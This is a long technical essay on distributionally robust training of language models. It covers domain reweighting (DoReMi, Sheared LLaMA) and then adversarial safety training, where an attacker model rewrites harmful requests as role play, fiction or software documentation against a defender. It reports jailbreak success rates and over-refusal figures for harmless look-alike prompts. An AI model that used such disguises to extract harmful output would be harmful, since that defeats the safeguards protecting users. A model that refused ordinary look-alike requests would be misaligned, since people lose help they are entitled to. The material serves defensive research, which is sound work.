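In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) wanted a model that would do well on restaurant reviews even if most of its training text was news. Their models had a perplexity of 32 on Yelp reviews after training on Yelp alone, and 43 after training on 10% Yelp and 90% news. (Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss, so these are losses of about 3.47 and 3.76.) The experiments kept the number of Yelp sentences at 500,000 and varied the amount of news, so the model did worse because of the added news, not because it had fewer reviews.

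CVaR over individual sentences made the problem much worse. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, perplexity on Yelp exceeded 80 for every mixture. The worst fifth of sentences can be garbled text that matches no real source, and a model that assigns more probability to garbled sentences has to assign less to sensible ones.

Oren and colleagues therefore took the worst case over topics. They sorted the sentences into ten topics with latent Dirichlet allocation, an algorithm that finds words that tend to occur together. Their ambiguity set allows a topic's weight to rise to at most $1/\alpha$ times its share of the training data, but keeps the mixture of sentences within each topic fixed. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a topic with 10% of the sentences can get half the weight, while a garbled sentence can gain weight only along with the rest of its topic.

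Training repeatedly ranks the topics by their average past loss, with recent losses counting more, and gives those with the highest averages as much weight as the cap allows. Every topic keeps at least a tenth of its normal weight, which helps keep training stable.

This ranking uses excess loss, measured for each topic against a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. A bigram model estimates the lowest possible loss poorly, but Oren and colleagues point out that the reference only has to be right up to a constant. If it is too high by 0.5 on every topic, the ranking stays the same. An error that differs between topics can change the ranking. In the GitHub example, a reference that was too high by 0.2 on GitHub alone would reduce GitHub's excess loss to 0.004 and make C4 the worse domain.

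With 10% Yelp in the training data, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on Yelp by 5.5 points, which is half the increase caused by adding the news. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. When Oren and colleagues removed the baseline, the method focused almost entirely on news and neglected the rare reviews it was supposed to protect, because news has higher entropy than restaurant reviews.

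### DoReMi

Four years later, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used excess loss to choose the pretraining mixture for a much larger model. Their main dataset was the Pile, a public collection of text in 22 domains, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model, with 280 million parameters, on the Pile's default proportions.
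2. Train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO on the excess loss, and average the domain weights over the whole run.
3. Sample a new dataset in those averaged proportions and train the full model, with 8 billion parameters, in the ordinary way.

Group DRO normally produces a robust model. DoReMi discards that model and keeps only the domain weights, so the final model isn't guaranteed to have group DRO's worst-case protection.

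The new weights raised Pile-CC, a broad collection of web pages, from its default 11% of the data to 61%, and cut ArXiv research papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. Average accuracy on five language tasks, mostly question answering, rose from 20.0% to 26.6%. The 8B model reached the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

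The loss also fell in all 22 domains, even those that had lost most of their data. Xie and colleagues use three artificial domains with a shared vocabulary of three words to explain how this can happen. The first domain contains only one of the words, the second contains all three with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third contains all three with equal probability. A model that starts by giving each word equal probability already predicts the third domain as well as possible, and it needs only a few examples to learn the first. DoReMi gave the domains weights of 39%, 61% and 0%, and the loss in all three was lower than with equal weights. Weighting by raw loss would eventually favor the third domain because it has the highest entropy, even though the model has nothing to learn from it.

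Xie and colleagues then tested the two parts of the excess loss separately, using models with 280 million parameters throughout:

| Source of the domain weights | Loss in worst domain | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pile defaults | 2.39 | 2.32 |
| Proxy's raw loss (favors hard domains) | 2.66 | 2.62 |
| Reference's loss, negated (favors easy domains) | 4.27 | 4.18 |
| Excess loss | 2.19 | 2.13 |

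Weighting domains by raw loss increased even the worst-domain loss, which it is meant to minimize. This is the clearest evidence that the subtraction matters, although it comes from one small model size.

The 8B baseline's losses were surprisingly close together, between 1.58 and 1.71 in all 22 domains, whereas Xia and colleagues expected losses from 0.69 to 2.03 across seven domains for a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Differences in data and tokenization may explain some of this, but the accuracy scores are probably better evidence for DoReMi than the domain losses.

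Even the accuracy gain depends on the size of the small models. Xie and colleagues trained the 8B model with weights from four sizes of proxy:

| Parameters in reference and proxy | Accuracy of the 8B model | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 21.1% | 1.1 points |
| 150 million | 22.5% | 2.5 points |
| 280 million | 26.6% | 6.5 points |
| 1 billion | 22.4% | 2.3 points |

The 6.5-point gain is more than twice as large as any of the other three. The weights also varied with the proxy model, so these small models did not identify a single best mixture. With the billion-parameter proxy, Pile-CC got 12% of the data instead of 61%, and another web collection, OpenWebText2, got 33% instead of 10%.

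The billion-parameter proxy model, trained with group DRO, did worse than an ordinarily trained model of the same size in all 22 domains. This should worry anyone who plans to fine-tune with group DRO and keep the robust model. Xie and colleagues suspect that scaling the loss by domain works less well than sampling more data from the domain.

### Sheared LLaMA

Xia and colleagues adjusted the proportions during the main training run, so they needed no proxy. They pruned LLaMA2-7B, removing parts of the network to make smaller models, and then trained those models on 50 billion tokens to recover the lost performance. Pruning had hurt some domains more than others. With the original data proportions, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's loss on GitHub fell below the reference, while its loss on C4 stayed well above it.

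The reference losses are predictions for a LLaMA2 model of the smaller size trained from scratch. For each domain, Xia and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of the 7B, 13B and 70B models and extrapolated it to the smaller size. All three models were trained on the same amount of data, so the curve has three unknown constants. Fitting them uses all three losses, leaving none to check the fit, and Xia and colleagues warn that the predictions may be biased.

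Dynamic batch loading measures the loss on held-out text from each domain every 400 steps. It subtracts the reference loss, sets negative results to zero and updates each domain's share as group DRO does. The next batches follow the new proportions. Over the run, C4's share rose from 15.0% to 49.2%. The losses in all the domains ended up about equally far from their reference losses, and the model did better on downstream tasks than one trained with the original proportions.

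This success is weaker evidence for weighting by excess loss than it looks, because dynamic batch loading mainly added data from C4 and books, the two domains with the highest reference losses. Weighting by raw loss would probably have favored the same domains, although it would have kept increasing their weights after the model had reached their reference losses.

Xia and colleagues also tried the original 7B model's losses as the reference. GitHub then made up 0.4% of the 2.7-billion-parameter model's training data instead of 0.8%. The model solved 5.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, within five attempts, compared with 9.2% when trained with the predicted reference. Both scores are low, and each comes from a single model, but they suggest that changing the reference can change what the model learns to do.

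### Comparisons with simpler mixtures

*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared DoReMi and several other existing methods, including some that fit a curve to trial runs with different mixtures, with training on equal proportions of each domain. None of the existing methods consistently beat equal proportions on average perplexity, and the worst result was 6.9 points worse. The models had 160 million parameters, and five of the six combinations of domains tested had only two or three domains.

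Chen and colleagues trace the failures to inaccurate assumptions about how domains affect each other. They show that DoReMi and two similar methods behave as if the loss in domain $i$ changed from one round of training to the next according to

$$L_i^{t+1} = L_i^t - b^t \sum_{j} A_{ij}^t\, p_j^t$$

where $p_j^t$ is the share of domain $j$ in round $t$, $b^t$ is a scaling factor and $A_{ij}^t$ describes how much training on domain $j$ reduces the loss in domain $i$. The formula itself fitted real training runs well, but the methods used poor values for $A$. In DoReMi, $A_{ij}$ is zero whenever $i$ and $j$ differ, as if training on one domain never helped another. DoReMi's own results make this implausible, since the loss on ArXiv fell from 1.64 to 1.38 after ArXiv had lost almost all its data.

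Chen and colleagues' method, Aioli, estimates $A$ from the losses during the run. It beat equal proportions in all six settings, but the average gain was small, at 0.27 perplexity points.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to DoReMi, which minimizes the worst excess loss, while Chen and colleagues scored the average. Their models were also small and most of their settings had few domains, whereas Xie and colleagues found DoReMi more effective with 22 domains than with eight. However, the eight-domain experiment agrees with Chen and colleagues in one respect, because one round of DoReMi only matched the accuracy of equal proportions. DoReMi needed a second round, with a reference model trained on the first round's domain weights, to match proportions tuned on the test tasks. Its large gain on the Pile was over default proportions that the dataset's creators had chosen by rule of thumb.

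A more recent experiment improves the weight updates but doesn't settle whether updating the weights is worthwhile. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) mainly prove results about a single artificial neuron, but they also tried their algorithm on Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B. They replaced the update in dynamic batch loading with one that penalizes the KL divergence from equal weights and extrapolates, continuing the latest change in the weights slightly further in the same direction.

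After 92.4 million tokens, average accuracy on 11 tasks was 49.87%, compared with 48.91% for the original update. About two-thirds of that gain comes from one task, BoolQ, where accuracy rose from 56.4% to 63.6%. Without BoolQ, the average gain is about 0.3 points. Cao and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it covers less than 0.2% of the 50 billion tokens in the original Sheared LLaMA run. Their baseline, which they label DoReMi, is dynamic batch loading, so the experiment compares two ways of adjusting the domain proportions and doesn't test either against fixed proportions.

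Developers who want to use excess loss for fine-tuning should therefore also test equal proportions. This is feasible because fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining.

### Which reference model to use for harm categories

Applying excess loss to harm categories extrapolates from pretraining, where the domains are kinds of text and the loss measures how well the model predicts that text. The reason to try it is that safe responses also differ in how predictable they are. For example, refusals to help with fraud are probably much more uniform than good answers to people in distress.

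The most direct adaptation of DoReMi would use a reference model of the same size, trained on the same safety data with average loss. But if the reference learns little about a rare category, its loss there stays high. The excess loss is then small, so DRO gives the category little extra weight, even though it was meant to correct average-loss training's failure on rare categories.

A separate reference for each category, as in topic CVaR, avoids this because the categories don't compete with one another. But a reference model trained only on fraud prompts can reach a very low loss by refusing everything. The main model also has to answer harmless questions about money, so it may never match that loss, and the fraud category would keep its extra weight indefinitely. Including harmless look-alikes in the reference's training data would make the target more realistic. For small categories,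 the developer should also measure both losses on held-out prompts, as Xia and colleagues did, because a reference that has memorized its training examples will make the achievable loss look too low.

The most dangerous case is a reference that shares the defender's blind spots. In these invented figures, the target response to every disguised weapons request is a refusal:

| Category | Defender's loss | Reference's loss | Excess loss |
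|---|---|---|---|
| People in distress | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Fraud | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Weapons requests disguised as fiction | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |

The reference model's loss is high on distress because good answers vary, and high on the disguised weapons requests because it also fails to recognize the disguise. Weighting by excess loss therefore treats both categories as impossible to improve and moves weight to fraud, whereas weighting by raw loss would have favored the weapons requests. If the reference recognized the disguise and had a loss of 0.3 on those requests, their excess loss would be 3.7, by far the highest of any category.

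Two models are likely to share such gaps if they start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same safety data. Xie and colleagues gave their reference the same size and architecture as the proxy so that the losses would be on a similar scale. For safety, a reference from a different family with different safety training would be better, even if its losses needed rescaling. It might still fail on the same disguised prompts, so the developer should check its responses in any category where its loss is high. Wrong labels also produce a high loss in both models, and a developer can't distinguish them from shared gaps using the excess loss alone.

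Excess loss is less suitable when a judge scores the responses. If the defender responds harmfully to 40% of the disguised requests and the reference to 38%, the excess is only 2 percentage points. But a model can always decline, so the 38% is avoidable in a way that the entropy of a novel is not. For judged failures, it makes more sense to compare each category with a fixed limit, such as 1%, and keep extra weight on it until the model meets that limit.

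A high enough minimum weight for each category would limit the damage from a bad reference. DoReMi's minimum, applied to ten harm categories, would guarantee each one only 0.01% of the weight. Under the rule in topic CVaR, a category that normally makes up 5% of the data would keep at least 0.5%, but that minimum is only about one prompt in every three batches of 64. A developer worried about weapons requests should therefore set the minimum much higher.

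## Letting an attacker model write the training prompts

Reweighting can only emphasize prompts that somebody has already collected. If a training set contains harmful requests disguised as fiction but none disguised as software documentation, reweighting cannot train the defender on the missing disguise, but an attacker model can write prompts that use it. The attacker can also change its prompts as the defender improves, whereas a fixed set eventually contains no prompts that the defender still fails on.

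In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on a fixed set of prompts soon gave almost no harmful responses to those prompts. But a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way still responded harmfully to about half of the disguised harmful prompts in WildJailbreak. Giving the training prompts extra weight could hardly have helped, because the model had very little left to learn from them.

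### A language model as the worst-case distribution

Michel and colleagues went part of the way towards such an attacker in 2021. Their method, parametric DRO, trains a classifier with parameters $\theta$ against an adversary with parameters $\psi$. The adversary is a language model that gives a probability $q_\psi(x,y)$ to every text $x$ with label $y$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\psi:\, \mathrm{KL}(q_\psi \| p) \le \kappa} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q_\psi}\left[\ell(x,y;\theta)\right]$$

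Here $\kappa$ is the radius and $p$ is the distribution the training data came from. Since $p$ also gives some probability to texts nobody collected, the KL limit doesn't confine the adversary to the training set.

The obvious next step would be to let the adversary generate labeled examples and train the classifier on them. Michel and colleagues decided against it because the generated examples would be the classifier's only source of supervision. If the adversary began to write gibberish, or to label scathing reviews as positive, the classifier would have a high loss on them and would learn from nonsense. So they rewrite the expected loss as a weighted average over real examples:

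$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\psi}\left[\ell\right] = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\frac{q_\psi(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,\ell(x,y;\theta)\right]$$

Each example's weight is a likelihood ratio, its probability under the adversary divided by its probability under the data distribution $p$. Nobody can compute $p$, so a second language model, trained in the ordinary way on the same data, approximates it. The adversary starts as a copy of this model, so all the weights are 1 at first and training begins with the average loss. If the adversary later assigns a sentence three times the probability that the second model does, that sentence counts three times as much.

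Training the adversary is harder. No practical method keeps a large language model exactly inside a KL ball, so Michel and colleagues replace the limit with a penalty of strength $\tau$. The ideal adversary is then roughly the distribution that exponential weights produce, $q^*(x,y) \propto p(x,y)\,e^{\ell/\tau}$, and the trained adversary should match it as closely as a language model can. The penalized objective measures the mismatch by $\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi \| q^*)$, an average over text sampled from the adversary. Gradient estimates from these samples are very noisy, and computing the divergence again requires the unknown $p$.

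They therefore reverse the KL divergence and minimize $\mathrm{KL}(q^* \| q_\psi)$. That is an average over $q^*$, which reweighted real examples can estimate. Apart from a constant, the adversary's loss becomes

$$-\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{\ell(x,y;\theta)/\tau}\,\log q_\psi(x,y)\right]$$

where $Z$ is the mean of $e^{\ell/\tau}$, estimated over recent batches. This is ordinary language-model training in which high-loss examples count for more.

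An adversary trained with the original direction of the KL divergence can settle on a single kind of hard example, while the reversed direction pushes it to cover them all. Michel and colleagues call the swap a crude approximation, but it made training much more stable. On a toy problem with two groups of points, the unconstrained game always diverged. Adding a KL constraint gave a worst-group accuracy of 58.4%, with a standard deviation of 9.3 over ten runs. Reversing the KL raised the accuracy to 64.3% and cut the standard deviation to 1.3.

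An adversary language model that approximates exponential weights may still work better than the weights themselves. Making one sentence more probable tends to make similar sentences more probable too, so a pattern that recurs in many hard examples should gain more weight than an isolated labeling mistake. The adversary loses this advantage if it memorizes the training set.

### Choosing a checkpoint with stored adversaries

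Developers usually keep the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that does best on average on validation data. That rule works poorly for worst-case training, since a checkpoint can have the best average while performing badly on rare groups. Finding the worst case for each checkpoint would mean training a new adversary every time.

Michel and colleagues use the adversaries from the training run to choose a checkpoint. They compute each checkpoint's validation loss under each adversary's weights, and keep the checkpoint whose highest loss is lowest. The penalty lets some adversaries drift too far from the data, so the method discards any with an estimated KL divergence above $\log 10$, which is enough to move all the weight onto a tenth of the data. For each adversary, they need to store only the weights it gave to the validation examples.

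They tested this on BiasedSST, a set of sentences from film reviews. They put "so," in front of 95% of the negative sentences and 5% of the positive ones, so a classifier could be right about 95% of the time without learning anything about sentiment. Choosing the checkpoint by average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of 0% on validation data. Choosing it with the stored adversaries raised this to 32.2%, and choosing it with the true groups raised it to 51.0%.

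The table also includes two sets of tweets labeled for toxic language. Each tweet is grouped by its label and by the variety of English that a separate classifier assigned to it. Each pair of figures is worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent.

| Training | BiasedSST | 25,000 tweets | 100,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2.2 / 95.1 | 53.2 / 69.4 | 19.6 / 81.6 |
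| Topic CVaR | 5.2 / 95.0 | 45.3 / 61.7 | 16.5 / 80.5 |
| Exponential weights | 28.1 / 92.5 | 54.1 / 70.5 | 17.5 / 81.2 |
| Parametric DRO | 35.0 / 84.2 | 69.1 / 69.7 | 30.3 / 79.9 |
| Group DRO, groups known | 67.7 / 77.9 | 74.5 / 65.8 | 55.2 / 72.4 |

Parametric DRO did best among the methods that aren't given the groups. Its lead on BiasedSST is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 9.4 over five runs, and its worst-group accuracy of 35% is still worse than random guessing. The smaller set of tweets gives better evidence, because worst-group accuracy rose by almost 16 points over average-loss training without lowering average accuracy.

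On the larger set, labeling only the validation data by group helped more than the adversary did. When Michel and colleagues used these labels to choose checkpoints and settings, ordinary average-loss training reached 34.1% in the worst group, higher than parametric DRO without the labels. Parametric DRO with the labels reached 47.6%. A developer who can afford to label a small validation set by group should probably do that before training an adversary.

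*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) describes a successor that learns the weights directly, rescales them within each batch and needs little tuning. Like the original, it trains the classifier only on collected examples.

### Comparing samples instead of probabilities

Parametric DRO also needs to know how probable each example is under two models. Many generators provide only samples, for instance when a company offers its model through an online service. Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, published a version in July 2026 that needs nothing more than samples from the generator at the centre of the ambiguity set:

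$$\min_w \; \max_{\psi:\, S_\varepsilon(Q_\psi, P_0) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim Q_\psi}\left[f(w, Y)\right]$$

Here $w$ is a decision, $f$ is its loss when the outcome is $Y$, $P_0$ is the distribution of the central generator and $Q_\psi$ is that of an adversarial generator. The Sinkhorn divergence $S_\varepsilon$ compares two sets of samples by the total squared distance that samples must move to turn one set into the other. A smoothing term of strength $\varepsilon$ makes this total easy to differentiate. The divergence also subtracts half of the total obtained by comparing each set with itself, so that two identical distributions score zero.

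A KL ball around a finite set of samples contains no new outcomes. The Sinkhorn divergence stays small when a new outcome is close to an old one, so an ambiguity set built with it can contain new cases. These should be realistic because they have to come from a trained generator.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a robot that has to cross a space full of pedestrians, with a pretrained generator predicting where people will walk. Over 200 tasks, a robot that used the predictions as given had 22 collisions, and one that gave more weight to the worst predictions had 14. A method that shifted the predicted paths freely, without a generator, did worst, with 34 collisions and only 142 arrivals at the goal. Generative DRO had 11 collisions and 195 arrivals. The difference of three collisions between generative DRO and reweighting could be chance, but the poor results from free shifts suggest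 that training against unrealistic attacks can be worse than training against none. In a stocking problem much like Scarf's newspaper seller, not knowing the true demand adds to the cost. Generative DRO cut that extra cost by 60% in rare situations, while reweighting increased it slightly.

Applying the method to prompts would be difficult. The usual way to train the adversary requires outputs that change smoothly with its parameters, but a language model's outputs are discrete words. The method also needs a distance between prompts, and "how do I kill a process" is only one word away from "how do I kill a person". The guarantee that a small radius means a small change in loss assumes that the loss changes gradually between nearby prompts, and it does not between these two.

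### Rewards for the attacker and the defender

Self-RedTeam, a safety training method from Liu and colleagues, uses one language model as both attacker and defender, and trains the defender on prompts that the attacker writes. The attacker receives a plain seed prompt, harmful or harmless, and rewrites it. The defender responds to the rewritten prompt. Each role can reason in text that the other doesn't see. A judge then decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal.

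The defender gains a point for a harmless response and loses one for a harmful response. It gains another for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses it otherwise. The attacker's reward is the exact opposite, which makes the game zero-sum. If both parts count equally, the possible results are:

| Prompt | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
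| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The harmless seeds stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. They also give the attacker a reason to make harmless questions sound harmful, since it gets a reward of 0 instead of −2 when the defender refuses one. A separate reward keeps each rewritten prompt as harmful or harmless as its seed. Oddly, the defender gets no reward for a safe and useful answer to a harmful prompt, so it will learn to refuse such prompts.

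Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, disagree with both sharing one model between attacker and defender and using zero-sum rewards. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe as a defender. They also point out that in a zero-sum game the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor safe. Winning this way is easy and teaches the defender little about harmful requests.

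Their method, AdvGame, uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. It rewards the attacker when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a harmless one. Deflecting means offering safe information on a related subject instead of what the user asked for. The defender's goals are the reverse, and a gibberish response earns the attacker nothing.

AdvGame's judge compares responses instead of scoring them one by one. At each step:

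1. The attacker writes two versions of a seed prompt.
2. The defender writes two responses to each version, and the judge picks the better one for the defender's goal.
3. The judge compares the two winning responses and picks the version that served the attacker better. A version that changes the meaning of the seed loses to one that doesn't.
4. Both models update, each becoming more likely to produce its winning texts and less likely to produce the losing ones.

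Llama 3.1 refused to write attacks at all, so Paulus and colleagues had to use a copy without its safety training as the attacker.

### Taking turns, training together and going in circles

Developers have usually trained an attacker against a fixed defender, then trained the defender on the resulting prompts, and repeated the cycle. Liu and colleagues argue that the attacker then becomes expert at beating one frozen model. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame instead update the two roles together. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks relied on a single tactic, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks from Self-RedTeam.

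Updating together doesn't ensure that training settles down, as a small example shows. Suppose attackers have two disguises, fiction and translation, and the defender can become more careful about one only by becoming less careful about the other. Let $x$ be how far its caution leans towards translation and $y$ how far the attacks lean towards fiction, with zero meaning an even split. Take the defender's loss to be $xy$, which is positive when the attacks come where caution is lacking. At $x = y = 0$ neither side can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium. If both sides take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time,

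$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\, x_t$$

and squaring and adding gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

Each step moves the two sides further from the equilibrium, and with $\eta = 0.1$ the distance grows by 64% in 100 steps. The attacks favor fiction until the defender adapts, then shift to translation while the defender forgets fiction, and the cycle repeats. If the two sides update in turn, with the attacker responding to the defender's latest step, the circles stop widening, but the two sides still never converge.

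A penalty for moving away from the starting model can stop the circling. If we subtract $\frac{\beta}{2}$ times the square of each side's distance from an even split from that side's reward, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $(1-\eta\beta)^2 + \eta^2$. With $\eta$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, this factor is about 0.99, and the distance shrinks by 39% in 100 steps. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both have a KL penalty that serves this function. A weaker penalty requires smaller steps to stop the circling, and a stronger one keeps the defender closer to the model that the developer wanted to improve.

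Paulus and colleagues prove that their game has exactly one equilibrium, but the proof assumes that the defender can adjust its response to each prompt independently. In that case, the defender's best response to a prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it. In a neural network, learning to refuse one prompt changes the responses to others, so the proof doesn't apply. Michel and colleagues say that their own game may not have an equilibrium, and that simultaneous gradient steps may never reach one if it exists.

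Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reach an equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt with a response that the judge rates as safe. The proof assumes that an unsafe response has a reward of −1 and a refusal has a reward of at least 0. If some prompt drew an unsafe response, the attacker could send only that prompt, and the defender would always get −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the two would not have been in equilibrium.

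According to the paper, this doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt. A real model samples its responses, so it could earn +1 on half of its responses to a prompt and −1 on the other half, for an average of 0. The proof doesn't rule this out for prompts the attacker never sends.

Developers can at least check for circling. They can borrow the idea of stored adversaries by saving copies of the attacker at regular intervals and testing each new defender against all of them. If a defender resists the current attacker but fails against an earlier one, it has lost some of the robustness it gained earlier in training.

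### How much the attacker adds

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on seed prompts from the plain half of WildJailbreak, then tested them on disguised prompts and against the automated attacks PAIR and GCG. PAIR writes readable prompts and revises them after each failure, while GCG produces mostly unreadable strings. All figures are percentages, and the last column shows the share of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that the model still answered.

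| Model | Training | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | PAIR | GCG | Look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 31.6 | 69.6 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen | Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 37.2 | 23.4 | 98.4 |
| Qwen | AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 25.3 | 94.4 |
| Llama | None | 25.0 | 58.6 | 42.5 | 42.8 | 98.8 |
| Llama | Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 72.8 |
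| Llama | AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 9.1 | 24.4 | 69.9 |

AdvGame made both models much harder to attack with readable prompts. The gains probably don't come only from fitting the training judge, because a different model, GPT-4o, scored the HarmBench and WildJailbreak tests. On Qwen, AdvGame did no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG, which makes sense because training keeps the attacker's prompts readable. After AdvGame, Llama refused about 30% of WildJailbreak's harmless look-alikes, which seems too large a share for the paper to describe compliance as slightly decreased. But on XSTest, another test of over-refusal, Llama answered 88.0% of the harmless prompts, up from 84.4%. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, also rose from 29.9 to 32.8.

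The Llama comparison with Self-RedTeam calls for some caution because Paulus and colleagues trained the Self-RedTeam model themselves from the public code. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 29.9 to 13.1. In Liu and colleagues' own run, the score fell only from 24.7 to 21.4, and the model still answered 93.6% of the look-alikes. Liu and colleagues had mixed in ordinary supervised fine-tuning to protect helpfulness, and Paulus and colleagues may not have done so.

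Paulus and colleagues removed parts of AdvGame one at a time on Qwen to find out which ones mattered. DAN is a set of jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores responses one by one | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
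| No moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

An attacker that rewrites prompts but never adapts gave 87% of the improvement on WildJailbreak and nearly all of it on HarmBench. The evidence that new prompts help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the attacker has to adapt. Adaptation still halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak, and it may matter more in runs longer than these, which lasted at most 1,000 steps.

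The moving average made a larger difference than the attacker's learning. In the full version, both models learn from texts generated with a moving average of their recent parameters instead of the latest ones. Without the averaging, almost half of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the models otherwise overfit to each other's most recent changes. The experiment doesn't distinguish this from circling, which would look much the same.

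Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with training only the defender, using Qwen2.5-14B and the same supervised fine-tuning in both cases. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 74.2% before training to 37.2% with self-play and 50.5% without it. On DAN the two rates were nearly the same, at 10.6% and 10.4%. They describe training data made up of plain prompts, half harmful and half harmless, so the defender trained alone may never have seen a disguised one. If so, self-play could have done better on WildJailbreak only because it supplied disguised prompts, and a fixed attacker might have closed most of the 13-point gap, as it did for AdvGame.

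Self-play also helped less against attacks unlike the ones used in training. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker sends one prompt and the defender responds once. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate of PAIR, which also tries to get a harmful response with a single prompt, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. X-Teaming spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, and its success rate fell only from 76% to 66%, a difference of five of the 50 test behaviours.

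### Automated attacks at an AI company

AdvGame comes from research at Meta. It describes the standard ways to make a model safe: collecting harmful prompts by hand and training on prompts that automated attacks find, often over several rounds. It also reports that official instruction-tuned models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, remain far from robust against attacks that adapt to them. The experiments use small open models and don't show that Meta trains its products with AdvGame.

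Cost is unlikely to stop a large company from training models this way. Each AdvGame run took at most 48 hours on 16 high-end GPUs, and Self-RedTeam needed about two to four hours on four GPUs.

Co-training produces a capable attacker as well as a safer defender. With ten attempts at each harmful behaviour, AdvGame's attacker elicited 55.6% of the behaviours from the original Qwen model and 11.3% from the defender it had trained with. Paulus and colleagues recommend using the attacker to look for weaknesses in other models before their release, and restricting it and its prompts to authorized testing in controlled settings.

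## Which prompt distributions an attacker covers

An attacker model writes some kinds of prompt often and others never, so training against it may leave out the distribution of prompts that the defender receives in use. Developers who train against an attacker seldom write down an ambiguity set, but the attacker's reward and the rule for selecting its prompts imply one, which may differ from the set the developers would have chosen.

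### Attackers with a reference model

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both penalize the attacker for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the attacker as it was before training. Suppose the attacker's reward for a prompt $x$ is the defender's loss $\ell(x)$, minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the reference distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$. The best distribution for the attacker then has the same exponential form as in parametric DRO, $p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\ell(x)/\tau}$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give this solution for models that learn to write high-reward responses. The centre of the ambiguity set is now the attacker's reference model instead of the training set. Neither has to resemble what users send. In this invented example, $\tau$ is 1 and the reference model knows three ways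 to disguise a harmful request:

| Disguise | Share in the reference model's prompts | Defender's loss | Share in the ideal attacker's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 90% | 0.1 | 75% |
| Fiction | 9.9% | 1.0 | 20% |
| Software documentation | 0.1% | 4.0 | 4% |

The defender does worst on prompts disguised as software documentation, but only 4% of the ideal attacker's prompts use this disguise, because the reference model rarely uses it. If half of the real attacks used it, the defender would have had little practice on them. The choice of reference model therefore affects which attacks are covered in training. When AdvGame switched to a Llama attacker without safety training, it also moved the centre of its ambiguity set.

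The radius also changes with the defender's losses. In the example, the ideal attacker's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.17. If the loss on software documentation doubles to 8.0, 70% of the attacker's prompts use that disguise and the divergence rises to 4.3. If the defender brings all three losses down to 0.1, the attacker's prompt distribution matches the reference model's and the divergence falls to zero. With a constant $\tau$, the ambiguity set therefore shrinks as the defender improves. A developer who wants to keep the same breadth of protection has to lower $\tau$ during training.

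In both methods the developer also supplies seed prompts, and the attacker only rewrites them. The attacker therefore searches for the worst wording of each seed but doesn't change the mix of seeds. If weapons requests are 1% of the seeds, they remain 1% of the training prompts no matter how badly the defender handles them. This kind of attacker therefore can't replace severity weights or group DRO.

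### Attackers without a reference model

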